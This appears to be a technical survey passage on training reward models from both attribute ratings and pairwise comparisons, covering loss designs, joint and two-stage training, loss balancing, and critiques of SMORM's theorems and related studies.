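The margin loss stays high for some pairs that the model already orders correctly, such as the one in the second row. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could drive the model away from correct predictions. That pair alone can't have this effect, because its gradient widens a gap that is already in the right direction. But the loss does direct training effort toward widening such gaps.

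The difference is clearer in the gradients. The gradient with respect to the gap Δ has size σ(m − Δ) for the margin loss, which never exceeds 1, and m σ(−Δ) for the scaled loss, which can approach m. In the last row of the table, where the model gets a clear preference badly wrong, these sizes are 1.0 and 2.9. In the first row, where the model is right by a wide margin, they are 0.5 and 0.14. The scaled loss therefore concentrates on clear preferences that the model gets wrong. It also gives less weight to the noisiest labels, because labellers make more errors on slight preferences.

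Wang and colleagues compared the designs on RewardBench:

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons only, regular loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons only, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons only, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then regular loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then margin loss | 93.0 |
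| Helpfulness regression, then scaled loss | 93.7 |
| The same, with weight extrapolation | 94.1 |

With the same prompts and responses, models trained on ratings and on comparisons scored almost equally well, at 93.0 and 92.7. Training on ratings and then comparisons raised the score to 93.7 with the scaled loss, but the regular and margin losses gave no improvement over ratings alone. Weight extrapolation added another 0.4 points by extending each weight's change during the comparison stage a little further in the same direction.

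Other evidence on the margin loss is also mixed. In Meta's tests, it raised average accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%, with most of the gain on pairs where labellers had a strong preference. In Zhang and colleagues' baselines, adding a margin raised a Gemma 2B model's RewardBench score from 64.2 to 66.1 but lowered a Mistral 7B model's score from 68.5 to 62.8.

In a follow-up test, Wang and colleagues repeated the second stage with pairs made from the ratings, treating the higher-rated response as the winner. This model scored 92.9, slightly below its starting point, so the change of loss doesn't explain the improvement to 93.7. The result supports the view that the comparisons contributed information the ratings lacked.

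The order of the stages also mattered. When Wang and colleagues trained on comparisons first and helpfulness ratings second, the score was only 92.2. They attribute this to a mismatch in scale: their best comparison-trained model gave scores from about −34 to 3 on RewardBench, while the ratings run from 0 to 4, so regression on the ratings would start with very large errors. Using a new output layer for the second stage might avoid much of this problem.

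These differences are small, given that a RewardBench score near 93 has a sampling error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of each model, which makes all the scores somewhat too high. The ranking of the designs is plausible, but a gap of 0.7 points could easily reverse on another benchmark.

A model that used only the helpfulness score beat one that used five attributes by 0.6 points on RewardBench, which is the most awkward result for attribute labels. The helpfulness score can be used as it is, but a developer has to combine five attribute scores into one. Wang and colleagues chose the five weights by testing every combination of values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about 4 million in all, on RewardBench itself. That gave the five-attribute model an advantage, so poorly chosen weights can't explain its lower score. The other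 four attributes may still help people inspect the reward, but here they didn't make it more accurate.

Training in two stages requires little new code, and the resulting model has one output, like an ordinary reward model. Each stage can also have its own schedule. Wang and colleagues made two passes over the ratings but only one over the comparisons, because a second caused overfitting. But the second stage discards the scale that the ratings supplied. After the regression stage, a score of 4 meant "perfectly helpful", but in the final model a score of −15 was about as likely to belong to a chosen response as to a rejected one. A developer who needs a threshold should therefore keep a copy of the regression model.

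### Both at once on a shared backbone

Zhang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, train a preference head and several attribute heads together. They call the design SMORM, for "joint single and multi-objective reward model". Write f(x, y) for the backbone's features, w for the weights of the preference head, and W for the weights of the K attribute heads. The preference score is w · f(x, y), the attribute scores are W f(x, y), and the loss is

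L = average over comparisons of [−log σ(w · f(x, y_c) − w · f(x, y_r))] + average over rated responses of ‖W f(x, y) − s‖².

The two averages can come from different datasets with no prompts in common. A training step might draw some pairs from a large set of comparisons and some responses from a small set of ratings. Both losses change the backbone, so the preference head can use features that help predict correctness, and the attribute heads can use features that separate good responses from bad ones. The heads are a tiny part of the network, which has billions of weights. With 4,096 features and five attributes, W has about 20,000.

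A developer can compute the reward in three ways. SMORM-F uses only the preference head, SMORM-L takes the unweighted mean of the attribute heads, and SMORM-M averages the preference score with the attribute scores. SMORM-M needs some care because the preference score has no fixed scale. If the preference score varies by 10 points between responses while the attribute scores vary by 1, it will almost always determine which response scores higher.

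Zhang and colleagues trained models on two sets of data. One combined 400,000 comparisons from a public collection called Unified-Feedback with the UltraFeedback ratings. The other combined 40,000 of the comparisons with the HelpSteer2 ratings. The table shows each head's RewardBench score when trained alone and when trained jointly.

| Base model and number of comparisons | Preference head | Mean of attribute heads |
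|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 → 72.8 | 50.6 → 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 → 71.0 | 55.8 → 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 → 79.8 | 76.3 → 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 → 77.8 | 66.0 → 79.9 |

Joint training improved both heads in every case. With Mistral, the attribute heads overtook the preference head. Zhang and colleagues offer theorems to explain why the two losses help each other, but the theorems assume that the attribute scores and the preferences are positively related.

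The preference head's gains may not come entirely from adding a different kind of label. The joint models were trained on 20,000 or 240,000 rated responses that the comparison-only models were not, so some of the improvement may come from the extra text. Zhang and colleagues also took the comparison-only models' scores from an earlier paper, and small differences in training could matter. That paper's method, GRM, adds a text-generation loss and needs no ratings. Its best versions scored 71.5 and 69.5 with Gemma, and 79.5 and 76.4 with Mistral. SMORM's preference head beat them by only 0.3 to 1.5 points.

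Zhang and colleagues controlled for the extra text in a smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They turned the UltraFeedback ratings into comparisons and trained on both forms of the same data. The preference head's score rose from 52.9 to 56.4, and the attribute heads' score rose from 50.0 to 56.3. Combining the losses can therefore help even when it adds no new responses or judgements. Wang and colleagues gained nothing from turning ratings into comparisons, but their network was already far stronger. The 3B models started near chance, where almost any useful signal makes a difference.

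Joint training also improved accuracy on data from outside the training set. Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on 400,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings, then tested it on HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The preference head's accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 73.4% for a model trained on comparisons alone and 79.6% for GRM. On MT-Bench, the joint model only tied with GRM, at 73.4%. Gemma's preference head still did worse than guessing on the hard chat section of RewardBench after joint training, scoring 44% to 46%.

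Zhang and colleagues' 7B model, trained in this way, scored 89.0, effectively tied with the 88.8 of a 70B model trained on HelpSteer2 ratings, although they claim that theirs outperforms it. The smaller model also had 40,000 comparisons and a gating network, which chooses the attribute weights for each prompt. The same setup had scored only 79.9 with a plain mean of the attribute scores. Wang and colleagues later reached 92.4 with five-attribute regression on a newer 70B model. In the same table of larger models, the numbers for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B are one column out of place, so its overall score appears to be 93.7 when it is actually 92.0. SMORM's 8B model scored 90.4, so it is closer to the 340B model than it appears in the table.

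Joint training makes most sense when ratings are scarce and comparisons are plentiful, since the attribute heads gained the most. It also keeps the attribute scores on their original scale, which training in two stages does not. But the preference head's zero is still arbitrary, so a developer who wants a threshold has to apply it to the attribute heads. It isn't clear whether joint training is more accurate than training in two stages, because Wang and colleagues used a 70B model and Zhang and colleagues used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so their scores can't be compared directly.

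### Balancing the two losses

Adding two losses creates a problem that separate models avoid, because the losses have different units. A new head usually outputs numbers near zero, so if a response is rated 3 on each of five attributes, the squared error starts at about 5 × 3² = 45. The comparison loss for two equal scores starts at about 0.69.

The backbone's updates depend on the gradients rather than the size of the losses, but the gradients are unbalanced too. The derivative of the squared error with respect to each attribute score is 2 × (0 − 3) = −6, while the derivative of the comparison loss with respect to the gap is −0.5. The gradient from each of the five attribute heads is therefore 12 times as large as the gradient from the preference head. Most of this early gradient only moves the attribute scores toward the average rating of about 3.

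Standardizing the ratings before training removes the problem. For each attribute, the developer computes the mean and standard deviation over the training set and replaces each rating s with

z = (s − mean) / (standard deviation).

If the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.8, a rating of 4 standardizes to 1.25. A head that outputs 0 now predicts the average rating, and its squared error averages 1 over the training set. The total for five such heads is 5. If the developer divides by the number of attributes, it is 1, which is close to the pairwise loss of 0.69 when both responses get the same score. Multiplying a prediction by the standard deviation and adding the mean turns it back into a rating, so a prediction of 0.5 becomes 3.4.

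Standardizing also makes the balance independent of the rating scale. Without it, stretching a 0–4 scale to 1–10 would multiply every squared error by (9/4)², or about 5. But standardizing gives every attribute the same spread, including those that hardly vary. In HelpSteer2, responses averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, and labellers agreed poorly about it. Standardizing magnifies these small, noisy differences until they count as much as differences in helpfulness. It may be better to give such an attribute a lower weight or leave it out.

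The developer can then put a weight λ on the rating loss:

L = L_comparison + λ L_ratings.

Zhang and colleagues used λ = 1 by default and also tried 0.01, 0.1 and 10. At 0.01, the attribute heads did slightly worse than ones trained alone, presumably because the ratings had too little influence. At 10, the preference head did slightly worse than one trained alone. At 0.1 and 1, both heads beat their separately trained versions. This suggests that the weight only needs to be roughly right. The test covered only one pair of datasets, so a developer with other data should repeat it.

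How a developer samples the training examples can also change the balance. SMORM's loss averages over each dataset separately, so a set of 40,000 comparisons and a set of 20,000 ratings have equal weight when λ = 1. If the developer instead samples at random from the combined data, the larger dataset has more influence. The two kinds of label may also need different amounts of training, as they did for Wang and colleagues. In joint training, the developer can allow for this by going through the ratings twice for every pass through the comparisons.

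To tune the weight λ, I would hold out some comparisons and ratings, train with λ at 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, and measure the preference head's accuracy and the attribute heads' error.

Running the same test on models trained with each loss alone gives a baseline for each head. If no weight beats both baselines, separate models or training with one loss and then the other may work better. The benchmark used for the final score should not be used to make this choice. For example, in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) chose their attribute weights on held-out HelpSteer2 comparisons and kept RewardBench for the final test.

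### Choosing the type of attribute head

Squared error suits ratings averaged over several labellers, because the prediction that minimizes it is the mean. It treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which may not match how labellers use the scale. It also hides disagreement. If half the labellers would rate a response 1 and half would rate it 5, the best prediction is 3, a rating none of them would choose.

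A yes/no head is the natural choice for safety rules and rubric items, and the easiest to combine with comparisons. Its loss starts at 0.69, like the comparison loss, and its gradient never exceeds 1, so one badly wrong prediction can't dominate a training step. The main risk is imbalance between the two answers. In Sparrow's data, people found violations of the rule against legal advice in only 8% of cases. A head that always predicted obedience would be right 92% of the time but would catch no violations. Developers should therefore check how many violations the head catches, as well as its accuracy.

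Turning graded labels into yes or no also loses information. Sparrow's raters had five options, from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". DeepMind merged the two options on each side and threw away the "unsure" labels, which may have marked some of the most instructive cases.

An ordinal head keeps the grades and their order without assuming that they are evenly spaced. It produces one score r for each attribute and learns a series of increasing cut-offs c_1, c_2 and so on, with

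P(rating ≥ j) = σ(r − c_j).

Suppose the grades run from 0 to 4 and the cut-offs are −3, −1, 1 and 3. A score of 2 gives a 73% chance of a rating of at least 3 and a 27% chance of a 4, so the probability of exactly 3 is 46%. If the label is 3, the loss is −log 0.46, or 0.77. When labellers rarely give the top grade, training can raise the last cut-off instead of distorting the score. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used squared error, so the case for ordinal heads here is based on the form of the labels rather than on benchmark results.

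*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) addresses disagreement by predicting several percentiles of the rating distribution, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th. For the 90th percentile, a prediction that is 1 point too low adds 0.9 to the loss and one that is 1 point too high adds 0.1, so the loss is smallest when about 90% of the labels fall below the prediction. Dorka trained the prediction heads on the features of a frozen backbone, then used comparisons to train a gating network that combines the attributes.

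The resulting 8B model scored 91.2 on RewardBench. ArmoRM, a similar model with ordinary regression heads, scored 90.8. That gap is too small to show that quantile heads are more accurate. Unlike regression heads, though, they predict the spread of ratings, so a policy can use them to avoid responses that some people would strongly dislike even if the average rating is good. The heads need to be trained on individual ratings, because averaging the ratings first removes much of the disagreement that the heads should learn.

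### Attribute heads in current reward models

Attribute heads did well on RewardBench for a long time. In September 2025, a 27B model built on Gemma 2 with Dorka's method ranked third on the leaderboard, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). A Skywork model of the same size, also built on Gemma 2, ranked fourth, and ArmoRM ranked 24th.

RewardBench scores are now a poor guide to which of the top models is better. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports a RewardBench score of 94.3 for Skywork's 27B model and 93.7 for a newer 8B model, Skywork-Reward-V2. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors and ignores style, the older model scores 70.0 and the newer one 82.6. Both Skywork models were trained on comparisons. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the attribute-based Nemotron-4-340B and ArmoRM scored 69.5 and 67.8 on RM-Bench. The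 newer Skywork model is well ahead of them, but it had a newer base model and different training data, so the gap isn't evidence that training on ratings is harmful.

Wang and colleagues published their results before RewardBench 2 existed, and Zhang and colleagues tested on the original RewardBench and RM-Bench. Their gains may not carry over to RewardBench 2, which is harder. For reference, the best model in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), built on Qwen3-32B, scores 74.4 on RewardBench 2.

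Attribute heads no longer seem to be the usual choice for a leading open reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026) still describes a single score trained on comparisons as the standard design. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) compares its own model with seven that it calls "top-tier", none of which has attribute heads of the kind used in HelpSteer2 or SMORM. One is a Bradley–Terry model from Skywork. The other six are generative reward models, which write out a judgement before giving a verdict, and one of them uses rubrics. Attribute-based models still appear in some comparisons, mostly as older baselines. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a new 8B model scores 93.6 on RewardBench, ahead of the attribute-based Nemotron-4-340B at 92.2 and ArmoRM at 90.8.

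Model size may explain part of the move towards generative reward models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models that output a single score did better than generative models at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion. Generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. However, generative models are slower because they write text for every judgement, while a model with linear heads needs only one pass through the network.

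For developers who want linear heads, the base model can matter as much as the training design. Ahrabian and colleagues trained 40 base models on HelpSteer2's comparisons and, separately, on its five attribute ratings. Within each size group, replacing the usual Llama 3 model with the best alternative raised the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. These gains are comparable to SMORM's and far larger than the 0.7 points Wang and colleagues gained by adding comparisons to ratings.

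## When the two training signals help each other and when they conflict

Suppose a labeller prefers response A to response B, but the ratings give A a 2 and B a 3. A reward model with a single score for each response can't fit both labels. If λ is the weight on the ratings, training minimizes

−log σ(r_A − r_B) + λ[(r_A − 2)² + (r_B − 3)²].

The comparison loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so it leaves their average where the ratings put it, at 2.5. Setting the derivatives to zero gives an equation for the gap d = r_A − r_B:

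d = −1 + σ(−d)/λ.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | Predicted chance that the labeller prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.70 | −0.40 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 3.12 | 1.88 | 1.24 | 78% |

At λ = 1 the model ranks B first, as the ratings do. At λ = 0.1 it ranks A first, and at λ = 0.5 the two responses tie. More generally, if the ratings favour B by g points, the tie falls at λ = 1/(2g). With λ = 0.4, the comparison determines the order when the ratings differ by one point, and the ratings determine it when they differ by two. This is reasonable because a one-point difference could easily be a rating mistake, but the rule would change with a different rating scale.

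In the same calculation, the labels can also help each other. If A and B have equal ratings and the labeller prefers A, the gap between their scores at λ = 1 is 0.40, so the comparison breaks the tie. Roughly one pair in eight in HelpSteer2 was of this kind. If the ratings agree with the comparison, with A at 3 and B at 2, the gap is 1.23 instead of the 1 given by the ratings alone. Training on a single comparison always favours a wider gap, so it moves the scores slightly away from the ratings even when both labels give the same order.

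### What separate heads solve

A model with a preference head and an attribute head can fit both labels exactly. Suppose the backbone represents each response with two features, format compliance and factual detail, and that A has features (1, 2) and B has (0, 3). An attribute head with weights (0, 1) gives the correct ratings, 2 and 3. A preference head with weights (2, 1) gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 3, and it still scores the more detailed response higher when both responses follow the requested format or neither does.

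This works only because the backbone has a feature for format. If detail were the only feature, the preference head would have to rank either this pair or the ordinary pairs wrongly. Separate heads therefore remove the direct conflict between the labels, but the heads still compete over their shared features.

The gradients show when the heads compete. Write w for the preference head's weights, v for the attribute head's weights, f_A for A's features, s_A for A's rating and p for the predicted chance that the labeller prefers A. The comparison loss has gradient −(1 − p)w with respect to f_A, and the rating loss has gradient 2(v · f_A − s_A)v. Their dot product is

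−2(1 − p)(v · f_A − s_A)(w · v).

If the two heads rely on similar features, w · v is positive. The product is then negative whenever the attribute head rates A too highly, because a step that raises A's preference score also raises its attribute rating, which should fall. If w and v are perpendicular, the product is zero, but the two losses can still interfere because the same weights produce the features of every response.

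*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) describes a related conflict in image generation. An image may win overall but be worse on one dimension, such as aesthetics, and training on the overall result then makes the model worse on that dimension. An attribute head avoids this because its target is still the rating. The conflict returns if the developer averages the heads into one reward.

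### SMORM's lemma and theorems

Zhang and colleagues support SMORM, their joint training method, with a lemma and two theorems. All three are weaker than they first appear.

The lemma states that a model whose scores are close to the true scores will also predict preferences well. The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so the error in a predicted preference is at most a quarter of the error in the gap between two scores. Zhang and colleagues then bound the average error in the gap by √(2 MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error of the individual scores. To check this constant, write e_A and e_B for the errors in the two scores, m for the mean square of each and ρ for the average of e_A e_B divided by m. Then

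average of (e_A − e_B)² = 2m(1 − ρ).

If the errors within a pair are uncorrelated, ρ is 0 and the constant √2 is correct. If they are positively correlated, the bound still holds but is loose. If they are negatively correlated, the bound can fail. The error in the gap is then at most 2√m, so replacing √2 with 2 repairs the lemma. Conflicting labels produce this worst case. At λ = 0.1 in the opening example, A's score is 1.12 above its rating and B's is 1.12 below, so the gap is off by 2.24, while √(2m) is only 1.58.

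Even the repaired lemma covers each head on its own. An accurate correctness head places no limit on the preference head's error.

The first theorem links the two heads through the inequality

average attribute score ≥ c × (preference score) − ε.

The main assumption is that the attribute heads, on average, give chosen responses a higher total score than rejected ones. The constant c grows with this difference in scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a policy trained only on the preference head must also do reasonably well on the attributes.

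The inequality covers only the average of the attribute scores, so correctness could fall by 2 points without changing that average if complexity and verbosity each rose by 1. It also gives only a lower bound on the average. If c is 0.5 and ε is 2, preference scores of 4 and 2 guarantee attribute averages of at least 0 and −1. The actual averages could be 1 and 3, which would reverse the preference order.

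The slack ε may be very large. It is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the smallest amount by which the features of chosen and rejected responses differ in any direction. With thousands of features, s will be small because some combination of them will hardly differ. If s is 0.0001, the multiplier is 100, and the lower bound could easily fall below the bottom of a 0–4 rating scale. The slack also grows with the part of the attribute heads that the preference head doesn't share, so the bound is tight only when the attribute scores are nearly multiples of the preference score and therefore add little to it.

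More importantly, the proof treats the features as fixed and solves for the best head of each kind. The result would be the same if the developer trained the two heads separately on a frozen backbone, so it can't explain why joint training improves the features. Zhang and colleagues argue that the link disappears if the developer doesn't train an attribute head. They derive this by setting the correlation between features and ratings to zero, but that correlation is a property of the data and doesn't depend on which heads the developer trains. The proof also replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared loss and assumes that both losses produce preference heads pointing in the same direction, which isn't true in general.

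The second theorem does address the backbone. It uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can pin down a model's parameters. Adding ratings to the comparisons adds information, and more information means less random error in the estimated parameters. Let g_0 be the gradient of the preference score with respect to the backbone's weights, g_k the gradient of attribute k's score and σ_kk the noise variance of that attribute's ratings. Along the direction g_0, the ratings add

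the sum over attributes of (1/σ_kk) × the average of (g_0 · g_k)².

Zhang and colleagues show that this sum is positive by assuming that attributes correlate positively with preferences. But every term is a square, so a negative correlation adds as much to the sum as an equally strong positive one. This makes sense for separate heads, since the preference head can give a feature a negative weight. It also means that the theorem can't be used to distinguish helpful ratings from conflicting ones.

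Any harm from conflict would appear in the bias, which the proof sets to about zero. A simpler case shows what this leaves out. Suppose the comparisons and the ratings each give an estimate of one shared parameter, with variances v_c and v_r, and the ratings' estimate is centred a distance b from the value that suits the comparisons. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives a squared error of

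v_c v_r / (v_c + v_r) + b² v_c² / (v_c + v_r)².

The first term is the theorem's reduced variance, and the second is the squared bias. The combination beats the comparisons alone only if b² < v_c + v_r. If both variances are 1, the ratings help when b is below about 1.4. With ten times as many labels of each kind, the variances fall to 0.1 and b must be below about 0.45. A second kind of label is therefore most useful when data is scarce, because a fixed disagreement between the two kinds does more harm as the dataset grows.

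SMORM's results fit this pattern, since joint training helped the preference head more with 40,000 comparisons than with 400,000. The two settings also used different ratings, though, so the amount of data may not fully explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues also give more direct evidence that comparisons help attribute heads. They tested pairs from RM-Bench in which the two responses have the same style and one contains an error. A model trained on HelpSteer2's ratings alone gave the right and wrong responses the same average correctness score. After joint training with 40,000 comparisons, the right responses scored 0.43 higher on a normalized scale. The variance of the difference in complexity scores, which should be close to zero for these pairs, fell from 1.29 to 0.11. The helpfulness gap also rose to 0.43, so the correctness head may partly have learned what people prefer in general.

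### When differences work better than ratings

Studies that tested comparisons and ratings separately have reported opposite results about which works better. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes two reward models for image generation, one trained on comparisons and one on absolute scores. Reinforcement learning with the score-trained model produced better-looking images with fewer artifacts. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) reports the reverse for generated driving scenes, with 95% test accuracy for a pairwise model and 91% for a "pointwise" one. But the pointwise model predicts preferences from σ(r_1 − r_2), as an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model does. The pairwise model differs in taking both images as input at once, so the result provides little evidence about ratings.

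Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, studied the question mathematically. In their setting, each prompt has several responses with numerical rewards. One method, value regression, fits the rewards directly. The other, value difference regression, fits the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both methods use the same labels, so any advantage comes from the loss. Lee and colleagues assume that the true reward has the form

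r*(x, y) = f*(x, y) + b*(x),

where the model is able to learn f*, and b* can be any shift that affects every response to a prompt equally. The shift might come from a strict labeller or an unusually hard prompt.

Such shifts can cause large errors in a model that fits ratings directly. For example, one prompt might have two answers of true quality 3 and 4, which a strict labeller rates 1 and 2. Another might have two answers of true quality 1 and 2, which a generous labeller rates 4 and 5. The best straight line through these four ratings slopes down, so the predicted rating falls by one point for each extra point of quality. Within each prompt, however, the better answer is rated one point higher, so regression on these differences recovers the correct slope.

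Lee and colleagues derive error bounds for a finite set of candidate reward functions. Their bound for value regression includes an error term that persists however much data the developer collects, and the shift b* can cause this error by itself. The bound for value difference regression has no such term. Another part of the error depends on the overall size of the rewards. It shrinks only as the number of prompts grows under value regression, but shrinks as the total number of responses grows under value difference regression.

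Differences aren't always better, because subtracting can discard useful information. For linear models, both bounds have a term for random error that depends on the features. With direct regression, it depends on how extreme a single response's features can be relative to typical ones. With differences, it depends on how extreme the difference between two responses' features can be. Lee and colleagues give a simple example for each side:

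- A response's feature is usually 1 and occasionally 2, and its reward is proportional to the feature. Every rating helps to estimate the proportion. A difference helps only if the pair contains one response of each type, and if the rarer type makes up 1% of responses, about 98% of pairs contain no information.
- One feature depends only on the prompt and is rarely active. Direct regression has to estimate its effect from a few examples. The feature cancels from every difference, so the other method can ignore it.

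These are upper bounds, and the actual errors may be smaller, but an experiment with simulated data showed the same trade-off. It used 200 prompts with eight responses each and measured regret, the reward lost by choosing the response that the model scores highest instead of the truly best one. When there was no prompt-level shift and some pairs were informative, direct regression had lower regret in all eight simulated problems. When informative pairs were rare (a setting of 2%), direct regression was better for small shifts and difference regression was better for large ones.

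Lee and colleagues also tested the two methods on language model outputs. They sampled 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, scored them with three existing reward models, and trained linear scorers on frozen features. With at least 64 labelled responses per prompt, difference regression had significantly lower regret for all three reward models. At 512 responses, regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower. HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, far below the range where the advantage was clear.

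The theory covers squared differences between numerical rewards, and Lee and colleagues leave the Bradley–Terry loss to future work. The theory also compares the two losses without combining them. Still, it gives a possible reason to use both, since ratings carry information that few pairs reveal and comparisons are unaffected by shifts between prompts. A joint loss doesn't remove those shifts from the ratings, however, so the shifts can still distort the shared features.

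### Joint training and merging

A developer can also train one model on ratings and another on comparisons, then average their weights. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, work out how this differs from joint training. Their judge models write a short rationale, then output a verdict on whether a response meets one criterion. Training uses both single responses and pairs, but the finished judge is given one response at a time.

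Suppose the single-response loss is lowest at the parameter value θ_s and the pair loss at θ_p. Near those points, each loss looks like a parabola with some curvature, H_s or H_p. If a fraction q of the training data consists of single responses, joint training arrives at

θ_joint = [q H_s θ_s + (1 − q) H_p θ_p] / [q H_s + (1 − q) H_p].

With many parameters, the curvatures are matrices and the division becomes a matrix inverse. Merging gives λθ_s + (1 − λ)θ_p, where λ is now the weight on the single-response model. If the curvatures are equal, the two methods give the same result at λ = q.

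Joint training and merging give different results when one loss is flatter than the other. Suppose training on rubric scores alone gives θ_s = 0, training on pairs alone gives θ_p = 1, and there are equal amounts of each kind of data. If the pair loss has a ninth of the rubric loss's curvature, joint training gives only 0.1, because the pairs hardly constrain this parameter. If it has nine times the curvature, joint training gives 0.9. Merging with equal weights gives 0.5 in both cases. Joint training therefore relies more on the pairs for the parameters where they are informative, while merging moves every parameter the same fraction of the way from θ_s to θ_p.

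Zangooei and colleagues derive two conditions from this for a pair loss to help a judge of single responses. First, the pair loss should already be near its minimum at θ_s, so that adding it doesn't pull the judge away from the best single-response solution. Second, it should be sharply curved in the directions that determine whether a response meets the criterion, because single responses often leave those directions uncertain.

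In one dataset, each pair consists of a labelled response and a new response to the same query that should get the opposite label. One language model wrote the new response, changing as little else as possible, and a second model checked the pair in both orders. In one example, the query asks how to pickpocket a stranger, the original response gives advice, and the new one refuses. A judge that labels both responses correctly will also choose the right one from the pair, so the two kinds of label can't conflict.

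Zangooei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of six yes/no criteria. The scores are macro-F1, which averages accuracy-like scores for the "yes" and "no" cases so both count equally.

| Criterion | Single responses only | Merged | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as human-written | 71.0 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| No criminal content | 89.4 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| No harmful content | 88.6 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
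| No hallucination | 94.9 | 90.9 | 99.6 |
| Correct tool parameters | 88.8 | 86.6 | 89.9 |
| Correct answer | 94.5 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Average | 87.9 | 86.6 | 90.4 |

Joint training performed best on every criterion, but each condition had only one training run per criterion, and the 1-point gain for harmful content is about as large as the variation between repeated tests of the same model. The joint model was also trained on about twice as many examples. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the new responses as ordinary labelled items, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from presenting them in pairs.

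Merging may also have been at a disadvantage. Its average score rose from 81.3 to 83.4 and 86.6 as the weight on the single-response model went from 0.25 to 0.5 and 0.75, the highest weight tested. A weight of 0.9 might have done better. Zangooei and colleagues' own theory predicts that some merged model will beat single-response training unless the two models make identical errors, because averaging reduces noise. The best weight is

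λ* = (1 + κ)/(1 + 2κ),

where κ is large when the models are noisy and make different errors, and small when their optimal parameters are far apart. At κ = 0.5 the best weight is 0.75, and at κ = 0.05 it is 0.95.

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) found the opposite ranking in *Prometheus 2*. They also trained language models as judges, some to rate a response from 1 to 5 and others to choose the better of two. Their results include clear negative transfer, where training on one task reduces accuracy on another.

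| Base model and training | Correlation with GPT-4's ratings | Accuracy on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, one format | 0.539 | 72.6% |
| Mistral 7B, joint | 0.485 | 73.1% |
| Mistral 7B, merged | 0.624 | 73.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, one format | 0.625 | 75.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, joint | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, merged | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Joint training hurt the ratings but hardly changed accuracy on comparisons, possibly because there were 200,000 pairs and only 100,000 ratings in the training data. Merging two models trained on the same format didn't help, so combining the formats seems to matter more than averaging alone.

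Zangooei and colleagues attribute the different rankings to how the data was built, but they mistakenly describe the ratings and comparisons in Prometheus 2 as separate collections. Separate collections would have given the two models different errors, which merging could average out. Kim and colleagues made the pairs from the same responses they used for the ratings, and the higher-rated response always won. The comparisons could therefore never contradict the ratings, and a model that rated every response correctly would have ordered every pair correctly. This means the first condition for a helpful pair loss roughly held in both studies.

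Both results can still be right, because the studies differ in other ways. Zangooei and colleagues' pairs were close to minimal edits, so they isolated the criterion better than the pairs in Prometheus 2, which could differ in many respects at once. Prometheus 2 also trained one model on 1,000 criteria and two output formats, while Zangooei and colleagues trained a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) for each criterion and tested only one format. Competition for the model's capacity is therefore a plausible cause of the negative transfer in Prometheus 2, though neither study tested this directly.

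Prometheus 2 shows that joint training can do harm even when the labels agree perfectly. SMORM-style models may not have the same problem, because they have a separate output layer for each kind of label and don't need to learn two ways of writing a judgement.

### Checking for conflict during training

A common test for conflict is the cosine between the two losses' gradients on the shared backbone. It is 1 when both losses call for the same change in the weights, 0 when the changes are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Write g_c for the gradient of the comparison loss and g_r for that of the rating loss. A small step of size η on the combined loss changes the comparison loss by about

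−η(‖g_c‖² + λ g_c · g_r).

The step therefore makes the comparison loss worse when

cosine < −‖g_c‖ / (λ‖g_r‖).

With λ = 1 and gradients of equal length, this can't happen. If the rating gradient is 12 times as long, a cosine of −0.09 is enough. A developer should therefore record the lengths of the gradients as well as the cosine. (The formula is for plain gradient descent. Optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's step, so the threshold is only a guide.)

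*When Distance Distracts* (2025) gives another reason to look at the gradient lengths. The size of the Bradley–Terry gradient depends on how wrong the model is and on how far apart the two responses are in the backbone's features. Two responses with nearly identical features give a small gradient even if the model orders them wrongly, so pairs with very different features dominate the average. The cosine is more informative when calculated separately for pairs where the labels agree and pairs where they disagree.

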